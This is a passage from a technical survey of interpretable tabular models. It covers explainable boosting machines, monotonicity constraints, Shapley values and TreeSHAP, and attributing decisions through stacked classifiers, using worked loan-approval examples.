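On the credit data, the differences in AUC are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so interactions added almost nothing. On the bike data, one-question trees did much worse, probably because the busy hours of a working day differ from those of a weekend. Most of the gain came from letting pairs of features interact.

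Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Revisited*, also found that the accuracy lost by using shallow trees varies by dataset. On a German credit dataset, XGBoost classified 80.4% of test cases correctly with one-question trees and 87.8% with trees up to five questions deep. On diabetes data, it classified 76.1% and 77.4% correctly. The researchers stopped every model at 100 trees, and shallow trees need more rounds to make up for their size, so these comparisons may overstate the loss.

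Even the loan rule contains an interaction. The additive score is 0.75 for (yes, yes, no) and 1.25 for (yes, yes, yes), although both kinds of applicant always got the loan. To match the outcomes exactly, the model would need an adjustment of +0.25 or −0.25 that depends on all three features at once, which requires trees with three questions. Its decisions are correct even without this adjustment, because every score is on the right side of the threshold.

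Deeper trees can represent interactions, but training may not find them. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) generated data with a parity pattern across two groups of three features, where the outcome depends on whether a count is odd or even. No single feature or pair in such a pattern helps predict the outcome. XGBoost, another boosting program called LightGBM and four readable methods all scored an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

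### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a boosted model that keeps the additive form by design. *InterpretML* (2019) presents it as part of a software package of the same name. The model is

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ),

where *g* turns a probability into log-odds for classification, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a table for a pair. Training visits the features in turn, adding a small tree for one feature at a time, and goes round many times. Then it looks for the pairs that would most reduce the remaining error and fits tables for a limited number of them. A prediction needs only lookups and addition.

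EBMs come close to ordinary boosted trees in accuracy on many datasets. Krishnamoorthy tuned and tested the models on 40 datasets and found an average AUC of 0.9188 for EBMs, 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. Sixteen of these datasets were synthetic and built around particular interactions. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM led with 0.9094, against 0.9080 for EBMs and 0.9079 for XGBoost. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EBMs with four interactions chosen by a new method had a better average rank than XGBoost on a set of regression datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that, among readable models, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, led on regression tasks, but no model led consistently in classification.

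Boosted trees are no longer clearly the best performers, though. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continually updated benchmark of 51 datasets chosen by hand from over a thousand. With tuning and averaging over several settings, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees.

*TabAbax* (2026) reports TabArena results from November 2026 in which the leaders are foundation models, neural networks trained beforehand on many tables. The top one, Kumo-Tabular, wins 95% of its comparisons. An EBM that matches XGBoost may therefore still be a good deal less accurate than the best unreadable model.

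An EBM can also be large. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, an EBM's curves and tables held 3,273 numbers on average, compared with 3,415 leaves for LightGBM and 1,708 for XGBoost. Numbers in a curve are much easier to take in than as many scattered leaves, but nobody could work through them all from memory. Models made of 120 to 131 short rules and terms had AUCs 0.007 to 0.014 lower than EBMs.

The curves can also mislead when features are correlated. The income curve shows how the score changes with income if everything else stays the same. If permanent employment carries some of the same information, the two curves split the effect, and each feature looks less important than steady employment is to the model.

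### Fixing the direction of an effect

Noise in the training data can produce a curve that dips, so that an applicant with a slightly higher income gets a lower score. Boosting programs can prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. During training, the program rejects any split that would put the higher value on the wrong side, and it limits the leaf values further down the tree to preserve that order.

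Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured what this costs on five credit datasets with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, a third boosting program. Koklev fixed the direction only for features where economic reasoning was clear, such as a higher debt burden meaning more risk. The table shows the average relative loss in AUC over the three programs:

| Dataset | Training cases | Features with a fixed direction | Loss in AUC |
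|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

The German figure is very uncertain because the test set had only 300 cases, and CatBoost even did slightly better with the constraint. The Polish result is worse than it looks, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases, and the error in the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9%. That would matter to a lender who sets interest rates from those probabilities.

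With a constraint on income, an applicant can be sure, without reading any trees, that earning more will never lower the score if nothing else changes. But the constraint does not show how much income counts, and a constrained model with hundreds of deep trees is still too large to read. Limits on depth and direction work better together. On the Taiwan credit data, Yang and colleagues fixed the direction of all 18 features in a model with trees of depth two, and the AUC fell from 0.774 to 0.772. They then removed the curves and tables that contributed least, reducing the model from 18 curves and 97 tables to 15 curves and 24 tables, and the AUC stayed at 0.772.

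## Shapley values for tree ensembles

Path contributions change with the order of a tree's questions, a weakness that Shapley values are meant to avoid. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. For a classifier, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

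### Averaging over every order

Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and guessing the model's output after each one. With nothing revealed, the guess is the average output over all applicants. After that, it is the average over applicants who share the revealed values. Let *v*(*S*) be the guess when the set of revealed features is *S*. With *M* features in total, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

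φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins *S*.

In the loan example, let all eight possible applicants be equally likely, and let the output be the decision, 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. For the applicant (yes, yes, no), the guess starts at 0.5. Revealing the steady income alone raises it to 0.75, and so does revealing the low debt. Revealing the blemished record alone lowers it to 0.25. Income and debt together bring it to 1, and either of them together with the record leaves it at 0.5. There are six orders:

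| Order of revealing | Income | Debt | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, record | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Debt, income, record | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Income, record, debt | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Debt, record, income | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Record, income, debt | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Record, debt, income | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+1/3** | **+1/3** | **−1/6** |

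The Shapley values add up to 0.5, which raises the output from 0.5 to 1. Each row also gives the path contributions in two of the twelve error-free trees with six leaves, so here the Shapley values are the path contributions averaged over those twelve trees.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give another argument against path contributions. In their example, a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations are equally common. The tree splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, the path contributions are 20 for fever and 40 for cough. They then add 10 points of risk for anyone with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. Cough now matters more, but its path contribution falls from 40 to 25. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35,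 while fever's stays at 30. Lundberg and colleagues prove that, among methods that divide up the output in this way, only Shapley values never lower a feature's credit when the model changes to rely on it more.

### Score and decision

The forest of three one-question trees makes the same decision but computes an average vote, which is 2/3 for this applicant. Each tree uses only one feature, so the order of revealing does not matter. Revealing income moves one vote from its average of 0.5 to 1, and a third of that change is 1/6. The table compares the Shapley values with the path contributions from the previous section:

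| Method and output | Starts at | Income | Debt | Payment record | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path contributions, tree that asks about income first | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Path contributions, forest of three trees | 0.5 | +0.083 | +0.083 | −0.083 | 0.583 |
| Shapley values, decision | 0.5 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley values, average vote | 0.5 | +1/6 | +1/6 | −1/6 | 2/3 |

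The two rows for the forest differ only because the path contributions used the share of approved cases in each leaf, not the votes.

The blemished record counts as much as the steady income in the average vote, but half as much in the decision. The boosted version of the rule helps explain why. Its score is 0.75, to which the three features contribute +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25. The threshold then turns 0.75 into 1. No single feature causes the extra 0.25, so the Shapley values divide it equally, adding 1/12 to each feature's contribution.

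Programs for tree ensembles normally explain the score. For XGBoost, the values add up to the log-odds by default. These values do not depend on the decision threshold. If the lender required all three trees to agree, it would refuse this applicant, but the values for the average vote would still be +1/6, +1/6 and −1/6. Values for the decision itself would answer the applicant's question more directly, but computing them exactly for a large ensemble can be very hard.

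### How TreeSHAP works

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the usual name for Shapley values applied to models, and TreeSHAP is the version for trees. TreeSHAP takes less computation than the direct method, which walks through the tree once for each set *S* to find *v*(*S*). At a question about a feature in *S*, the direct method follows the branch that matches the applicant's answer. At any other question, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. With 100 features there are more than 10³⁰ sets, so a separate walk for each is infeasible.

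TreeSHAP goes through the tree once for all sets of features. For each feature on the way to a leaf, it keeps two numbers: the share of training cases that took this branch, for sets without the feature, and a 1 or 0, for sets with it. The second number is 1 if the applicant's answer leads down this branch.

The algorithm also tracks how much weight reaches the current branch from feature sets of each size, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. It updates this list when the path reaches a new feature. For sets without the feature, it keeps the size the same and multiplies the weight by the share. For sets with the feature, it increases the size by one and multiplies the weight by 1 or 0. If a path asks about the same feature twice, such as whether income is above 30,000 and then above 50,000, the algorithm undoes the first update and makes a combined one.

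At a leaf, the algorithm takes each feature on the path in turn and undoes its update. This leaves the total weight *W* with which sets of the other features reach the leaf. The feature then gets

*W* × (second number − first number) × value of the leaf.

In the six-leaf loan tree, consider the leaf for steady income and low debt, which has the value 1. Both features have a share of 0.5, and the applicant's answers lead there. To find the credit for income, we need the weight for debt. Debt comes after income in half of the orders and contributes its share, 0.5. In the other half it comes first and contributes 1. So *W* is 0.75, and income gets 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 9/24. The other two approving leaves lie on paths the applicant does not take, but they still matter because some sets reach them:

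| Approving leaf | Income | Debt | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | +9/24 | +9/24 | 0 |
| Steady income, high debt, clean record | +1/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 |
| No steady income, low debt, clean record | −2/24 | +1/24 | −2/24 |
| **Total** | **+8/24** | **+8/24** | **−4/24** |

The refusing leaves have the value 0 and add nothing. The totals are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, as before.

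For an ensemble, TreeSHAP does this for each tree and adds the results, or averages them for a forest. This is exact because the estimate for a sum of trees is the sum of the trees' estimates, and the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of estimates with fixed weights. The shortcut works for the ensemble's score but not for a decision made by thresholding that score, because thresholding is not additive.

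The list is never longer than the path, and undoing an update takes about as many steps as the list has entries. A leaf with *D* features on its path therefore needs about *D*² steps. With *T* trees of up to *L* leaves and depth *D*, the number of steps for one case is proportional to *TLD*², compared with *TL*2ᴹ for the direct method. Lundberg and colleagues took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features.

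### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

The method above is path-dependent TreeSHAP. When a question asks about an unknown feature, it weights the branches by their shares of training cases. Interventional TreeSHAP uses a set of background cases instead. It copies the applicant's revealed features into each background case, runs the results through the tree and averages the outputs. The two variants agree when the features are independent, as in the loan data, but can differ sharply when features are correlated.

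Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give an example with 2,500 cases and two features, each either low or high. Both are low in 500 cases and both are high in 1,500, and each of the two mixed combinations has 250. The model outputs 10 if the features match and −5 if they do not, so the average output is 7. Two trees compute this function. One asks about the first feature first, and the other about the second. For a case where both features are low, the attributions are:

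| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about the first feature first | +4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about the second feature first | −1.25 | +4.25 |
| Interventional, either tree | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The path-dependent variant reverses the sign of both values when only the order of the questions changes. In the first tree, if only the first feature is known, the walk goes down the low branch, where two thirds of the 750 training cases also have a low second feature, and the guess is 5. If only the second feature is known, the walk follows both branches of the top question, weighted by their shares of all 2,500 cases, and the guess is −0.5. The correlation therefore affects only the first guess. The interventional guess is −0.5 in both cases.

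In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two trees that compute the same function and whose first questions reduce impurity almost equally, so training could easily produce either one. For at least 27% of cases, the path-dependent variant ranks a different feature first in one tree than in the other. This matters in lending because US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main factors behind a refusal. With the path-dependent variant, those factors could depend on which of two almost equally good questions training picked first.

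The effect also appears in real data. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on 96 benchmark datasets and estimated the average size of the main effects and interactions. The path-dependent estimates were off by more than 30% on 33 of the datasets. More data does not fix this, because the method converges to the wrong value. The interventional approach has ordinary sampling error instead. Its estimates were off by more than 30% on 18 datasets with 50 background cases and on nine with 100. But like shuffling, it can create impossible applicants.

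Shapley values also depend on the choice of background cases. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that interventional values are the average of attributions computed against each baseline separately. When our applicant (yes, yes, no) is compared only with an applicant who has three answers of no, income and debt each get half the credit for the approval, and the record gets none. Compared only with (yes, yes, yes), all three values are zero, because the lender approves both applicants. In one of their examples, a network predicted the risk of death for a 74-year-old man. Age and sex mattered a lot when the baseline was the general population. When the baseline was other older men, sex no longer had an effect and physical activity mattered much more.

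### What it costs in practice

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed TreeSHAP on models that detect attacks in network traffic. The models had similar accuracy, and each had to explain the same 5,000 cases with 39 features:

| Model | Trees | Greatest depth | Saved size | Time to classify | Time to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 1 | 20 | 0.5 MB | 0.0004 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
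| Random forest | 150 | 20 | 22.5 MB | 0.025 seconds | 700.8 seconds |
| XGBoost | 300 | 8 | 0.9 MB | 0.004 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

XGBoost had twice as many trees as the forest, but explaining it took about 1/476 of the time. Most of the gap comes from the size of the trees. Explanation time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth, and a tree of depth eight has at most 256 leaves, while a tree of depth 20 can have over a million. The saved forest was 25 times as large as the saved XGBoost model, so if file size roughly tracks the number of leaves, the formula gives a ratio of about 25 × (20/8)², or 156. The rest may be due to software, since Tolay's version of XGBoost probably included a faster algorithm than the original TreeSHAP. Each explanation time for 5,000 cases was measured only once, on one computer, but a factor of several hundred is too large to be noise.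 At these speeds, explaining all 3.1 million test cases would take 120 hours for the forest and about 15 minutes for XGBoost.

The faster algorithm comes from Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, and replaces the list of set sizes with an integral. Suppose we reveal each of the other features independently with probability *p*. In the loan example, revealing income raises the guess for the decision by 0.5 if both debt and record are already known, and by 0.25 otherwise. The expected rise is

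0.25(1 − *p*²) + 0.5*p*² = 0.25 + 0.25*p*².

Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 1/3, which is the Shapley value. For any tree, the expected rise is a polynomial in *p*, and a standard numerical method can integrate it exactly from its values at a few points. In practice, eight points were enough even for very deep trees, so the computation per leaf now hardly depends on depth.

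On 12 XGBoost models, the new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. It also fixes an accuracy problem in the original algorithm, which subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. The resulting rounding errors become serious once trees are more than 32 questions deep. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) had reached an equivalent calculation through gradients, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) applies the same kind of integration to a wider class of models.

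*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) translates trees into logical formulas and uses one procedure to compute Shapley values, interactions and related measures. Its preparatory step grows exponentially with tree depth, so it suits shallow trees. Liu and colleagues speed up interventional values by counting in advance how many background cases would reach each leaf if the tree ignored certain features. For a model with 20 trees of depth five, 8,000 cases to explain and 8,000 background cases, this cut the time from 295 seconds to 1.3. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) proved in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact interventional values for tree ensembles can be computed very quickly with enough parallel processors, though this result is theoretical.

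### What the values leave out

Interventional Shapley values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs and on the background cases, so two models that compute the same function get the same values. All five loan models make the same decisions, and each gets +1/3, +1/3 and −1/6 for its decision on the applicant (yes, yes, no). This is reassuring for an applicant, since the reason does not change when the lender swaps one implementation for another. But the values contain no information about how the model works, so they cannot distinguish a tree that a loan officer can read from a network of thousands of hidden units.

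The values also do not determine the function, because they merge each feature's own effect with its interactions. Liu and colleagues write a Shapley value as the feature's own effect, plus half of each interaction it has with one other feature, plus a third of each interaction among three, and so on. For the loan decision, income's own effect is 1/4, and a third of the three-way interaction adds 1/12, giving 1/3. An additive model whose contributions relative to its average were 1/3 for steady income, 1/3 for low debt and −1/6 for a blemished record would have the same attribution. Losing the steady income would lower the loan decision from 1 to 0, though a reader might infer from the attribution that the output would fall by only about 1/3.

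### Irrelevant features with large values

A feature can have a large Shapley value even though it makes no difference to the decision. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. For (yes, yes, no), the only such reason is steady income and low debt. The payment record is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −1/6.

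In the loan example, the relevant features at least have larger Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a decision tree with four yes/no features where this fails. When all four answers are no, features 2, 3 and 4 form the only sufficient reason of this kind, and changing any one of them flips the output. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but it has the largest absolute Shapley value. This happens because Shapley values average over cases where only some features are known. When only features 2 and 3 are known, the average output is 1/4, and revealing feature 1 raises it to 1/2, even though feature 1 has no effect once features 2, 3 and 4 are all known.

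A relevant feature can even get a value of zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) gives an example with two features, where the only one that matters scores 0 and the other scores 1/4. Credit limits can produce the same pattern. Suppose a lender gives a limit of $15,000 to anyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, people with low debt get $20,000 and people with high debt get nothing. If the four combinations are equally likely, the average limit is $12,500. An applicant with a guarantor and low debt gets $15,000 because of the guarantor, and would get the same with high debt. Revealing the guarantor first raises the expected limit by $2,500, while revealing it after the low debt lowers the expected limit from $17,500 to $15,000. These changes average to zero, so the guarantor gets a Shapley value of zero and low debt gets +$2,500.

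These examples are small and constructed, but the problem is not limited to small models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes/no features, some functions have Shapley values that rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with real-valued features and outputs. The 2023 proof does not establish how common such functions are among the models people train. Still, a lender who lists the features with the largest Shapley values in a refusal notice has no guarantee that the first one mattered to the decision.

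One reply is that people use the two methods to answer different questions. The record's −1/6 correctly measures how much a blemished record lowers the guess on average, over all the orders in which someone might learn the facts. It misleads a reader who takes it as part of the reason for this decision. Marques-Silva and Huang's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that the numbers are wrong, but right if it means that people should not read them as reasons.

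Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula and change what it divides. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) attributes the misleading results to the function *v*, not to the averaging over orders. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that *v* is an average because a classifier cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP averages over all ways of filling them in. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes a different *v*. One natural choice is to set *v*(*S*) to 1 if the features in *S* form a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. For the applicant (yes, yes, no), income and debt then get 1/2 each and the payment record gets 0. In the credit-limit example, the guarantor gets 1. However, someone has to check which sets are sufficient reasons, and TreeSHAP's shortcut of adding up the trees no longer applies.

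## Stacked classifiers: explaining a model whose inputs are other models

TreeSHAP works because an ensemble's score is a sum over its trees, but the meta-learner of a stacked classifier may combine its base models' outputs in any way. It usually receives only those outputs, not an applicant's income or debt. Explaining a rejection in terms of income therefore requires tracing the decision back through the meta-learner and then the base models.

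### Training the second level

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 under the name stacked generalization. The hard part is finding suitable training data for the meta-learner. Suppose a lender trains a fully grown decision tree on 80 past loan cases and uses it as one of the base models. The tree will be right about almost all of those cases because it has memorised them. A meta-learner trained on these predictions would rely on the tree far too much.

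Stacking avoids this with out-of-fold predictions. The lender divides the 80 cases into ten groups of eight, called folds. It trains each base model on nine folds, predicts the cases in the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. Every case then has a prediction from a version of each base model that did not train on it. With three base models, the meta-learner trains on 80 rows, each containing three predictions and the true outcome. Finally, the lender retrains each base model on all 80 cases and uses these versions for new applicants.

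This takes 34 training runs: 30 for the folds, three for the final base models and one for the meta-learner. It also means the meta-learner was trained on predictions from the fold versions, not from the final base models. Because decision trees can change a lot when the data change slightly, the tree that scores new applicants may use different splits from the ten trees that determined its weight. Some builders skip the retraining and average the fold versions' predictions instead. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, do this for the test cases of a credit stack with five base models and five folds, so each test prediction depends on 25 base models and a small neural network.

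A base model can pass the meta-learner either its predicted class or its estimated probability for each class. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, compared the two on ten datasets, using four kinds of meta-learner. Their base models were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model that treats the features as independent. Linear regression on the probabilities worked best. On nine datasets it had a lower error rate than the base model that cross-validation picked as best, and on the tenth it had the same error rate. On the largest dataset, with 20,000 cases, the best single model was wrong 25.0% of the time, linear regression on the classes 23.2% and linear regression on the probabilities 20.7%. The gain over the best base model was statistically significant only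 on the four largest datasets.

Probabilities help because they include each model's confidence. A model that gives an applicant a 51% chance of repaying and one that gives a 99% chance both predict "repays", so a meta-learner that receives only classes cannot distinguish them. But classes are easier to read, and a small tree over three yes/no votes is about as readable as a second level can be. Ting and Witten tried such a tree, and it beat the best base model on five datasets and lost to it on three.

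### What the meta-learner's weights show

A linear meta-learner multiplies each base model's output by a weight and adds up the results. On a dataset of 690 credit applications, Ting and Witten's stack gave the decision tree a weight of 0.63 for one of the two classes, naive Bayes 0.30 and the nearest-neighbour method 0.04. If the three models gave an applicant probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for that class, the score would be

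0.63 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.755.

Three quarters of this comes from the tree and almost nothing from the nearest-neighbour method. The nearest-neighbour method's small share makes sense because it misclassified about 28% of the applications, compared with about 17% for each of the other two models. But a weight reflects what a model adds to the others, not just how accurate it is. The tree got twice the weight of naive Bayes, even though their error rates were nearly the same. A good model can get a small weight if it mostly repeats another model's predictions.

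The weights also don't show which features the models used. The tree's weight of 0.63 doesn't show whether the tree relied on income or on the applicant's postcode. A loan officer who knows only the weights can report which model dominated a decision but cannot give the applicant a reason for it.

Without restrictions, some weights can be negative. In a test on simulated digit displays, the regression gave the tree a weight of −0.42 for one digit, so the more confident the tree was in that digit, the lower the digit's score. This can happen when base models overlap and the regression uses one to correct another. When Ting and Witten allowed only weights of zero or more, the three weights for this digit changed from −0.42, 0.47 and 0.56 to 0, 0.37 and 0.43. Over the ten datasets, the restriction barely changed the error rates. Leo Breiman had found the restriction essential for accuracy when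 stacking models that predict numbers, but for classification Ting and Witten recommend it only because it makes the weights easier to interpret.

A nonlinear meta-learner may not give each base model a fixed weight that people can read. Chen and colleagues stacked five neural networks that predicted mortality from health survey data. A logistic regression meta-learner relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. When the team used boosted trees instead, a higher risk estimate from one of those two networks lowered the final estimate. A doctor who saw only that network's output would probably expect a higher estimate to raise the final one.

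Some stacks also pass the original features to the meta-learner. This can improve accuracy, but a feature can then affect the decision both directly and through the base models. Suppose a base model computes 0.6 × income + 0.4 × debt, with both features coded as 1 for good and 0 for bad, and the meta-learner computes 0.5 × (base model) + 0.2 × income. The full effect of income is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5, so someone who looks only at the meta-learner's weight of 0.2 will underestimate it by more than half.

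### Adding up attributions through a linear meta-learner

With a linear meta-learner, one can get from models to features exactly. The Shapley values of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of the models' Shapley values:

φᵢ(stack) = β₁φᵢ(model 1) + β₂φᵢ(model 2) + … + β*ₖ*φᵢ(model *k*).

In the loan stack, base model A approves if income and debt are both good, B if at least one of them is, and C if the record is clean. Let the meta-learner average the three votes, so that each weight is 1/3. For the applicant (yes, yes, no), with all eight possible applicants as the baseline, the values are:

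| Model | Income | Debt | Payment record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3/8 | +3/8 | 0 | +3/4 |
| B | +1/8 | +1/8 | 0 | +1/4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Stack (average)** | **+1/6** | **+1/6** | **−1/6** | **+1/6** |

The bottom row is the same as for the average vote in the forest of three one-question trees because the stack and the forest are the same function. A and B both approve if income and debt are both good, and only B approves if just one of them is good. Together they therefore cast as many approving votes as there are good answers, as one tree for income and one for debt would.

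The sum is valid only if all the base models' values use the same baseline and are on the scale that the meta-learner receives. If one model's values compare the applicant with the general population and another's with approved applicants, their sum has no clear meaning.

A logistic regression meta-learner typically takes probabilities as inputs and computes the log-odds of the final output as a weighted sum of them. The base models' Shapley values must then divide up probabilities, but TreeSHAP programs explain XGBoost models in log-odds by default, so it is easy to use the wrong scale. Equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising them from 2 to 4 raises it only to 0.98.

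### Passing credit back through a nonlinear meta-learner

If the meta-learner is a network or a set of boosted trees, the weighted sum no longer applies. One solution is to treat the whole stack as a single function of the original features and estimate its Shapley values by running it on many inputs that mix the applicant's feature values with those of baseline cases. KernelSHAP and IME do this for any model, but they are slow, their estimates vary from run to run, and they require access to every model in the stack.

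Chen and colleagues propose a faster approximation, the generalized rescale rule, which compares the applicant with one baseline case at a time. It first divides the change in the final output among the base models, using Shapley values for the meta-learner. It then divides the change in each base model's output among the features. Last, it rescales those feature credits so that they add up to the credit that the base model received:

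credit through a model = feature's credit within the model × (model's credit ÷ change in the model's output).

A feature's total is the sum of its credits through all the base models. With many baseline cases, the rule averages the totals across them. If a base model gives the same output for the applicant and the baseline, the rule sets the fraction to zero. For deeper chains of models, the rule repeats the same step at each level.

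Suppose a strict lender approves only applicants with a steady income (*x*₁), low debt (*x*₂) and a clean record (*x*₃). One base model outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ both hold, the other outputs 1 if *x*₂ and *x*₃ both hold, and the meta-learner outputs 1 if both base models do. The applicant is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The final output rises from 0 to 1, and each base model gets half the credit. Within each base model, the two features share the credit equally, so each gets a quarter:

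| | Income (*x*₁) | Debt (*x*₂) | Payment record (*x*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the first base model | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Through the second base model | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Rescale rule** | **1/4** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **Exact Shapley values** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

The stack approves only if all three conditions hold, so no condition matters more than another. In the exact calculation, the last feature revealed gets all the credit, and each feature comes last in a third of the orders. The rule gives debt double credit only because debt feeds into two base models. Both rows add up to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

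The result therefore depends on how the lender built the stack. Interventional TreeSHAP would give each feature 1/3 for a single tree that computes the same function. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, unlike exact Shapley values, does not guarantee the same attributions for two models that compute the same function.

The error can be larger when the meta-learner also receives original features. Suppose a base model outputs 1 if an applicant has a steady income or low debt but not both, and the meta-learner approves if the base model outputs 1 or income is steady. This stack approves anyone with a steady income or low debt. For an applicant with both, compared with a baseline with neither, the exact attributions are 1/2 each. But the base model outputs 0 for both the applicant and the baseline, so the rule gives it no credit. Income gets 1 and debt gets 0, though low debt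 alone would have been enough for approval.

The rule is exact for some other stacks. If every model is linear, each output changes at a constant rate, and the fraction in the rule equals that rate. The rule is also exact for the loan stack with a majority vote as its meta-learner, although that vote is nonlinear. For (yes, yes, no), it gives the exact values against each of the eight possible baselines, and these average +1/3, +1/3 and −1/6. Users can generally measure the error only by comparing the result with that of a slower method.

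### Three chained credit models

Lending already uses chains of models, since a bank's model often takes in a credit score computed by another company's model. Chen and colleagues simulated such a chain to predict whether applicants for home equity credit lines would repay within two years, using data released by the credit-scoring firm FICO. They divided the 22 features among three models. A boosted "fraud" model used three features about when the applicant had opened accounts, and a neural "credit" model used nine features about past accounts and missed payments. A boosted bank model received both scores and the remaining ten features. The whole chain had an AUC of 0.681.

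Shapley values for the bank model alone ranked the fraud and credit scores as extremely important. Some of the bank's own features, such as how much of their credit limit an applicant was using, also ranked high. This explanation would be of little use to a refused applicant, who would learn only that two other companies had given them poor scores.

Chen and colleagues then used the rescale rule to trace the contributions of the two scores back to the original features. The fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last missed payment. Oddly, low values of this last feature counted in the applicant's favour, probably because the dataset uses negative codes for people who have never missed a payment. A reader who doesn't know this coding could misinterpret even an original feature.

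The rule also lets companies explain a joint decision without sharing their models. The bank calculates how much the fraud score contributed to each applicant's result and sends that number to the fraud company. The fraud company divides it among its own model's features and sends the result back. All the companies have to use the same baseline cases.

To test the attributions, Chen and colleagues took the five features with the largest positive credit, replaced their values with averages, and measured how far the prediction fell. They then did the same for negative credit, measuring how far the prediction rose. The rescale rule did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME and was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case, and was about ten times as fast.

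A similar test used a neural network that fed into boosted trees to recognise handwritten zeros. The rule did better than KernelSHAP and LIME, matched IME, and was about ten times as fast as the model-agnostic methods.

A test like this can confirm that the highest-ranked features affect the output, but not that their shares are correct. In the strict lender's stack, the rule ranks debt highest, and replacing debt with its baseline value turns approval into refusal. Replacing income or the payment record does the same. The rule would therefore pass the test even though it gives debt twice the share of the other two.

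Chen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for debugging and for finding patterns to investigate further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with full guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model, but they point out that neither may be possible when several companies own the parts of a chain. Consumer lending, the setting that motivated the method, is high-stakes and has many such chains, so an applicant may have to accept an approximate explanation.

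### How transparent a stack remains

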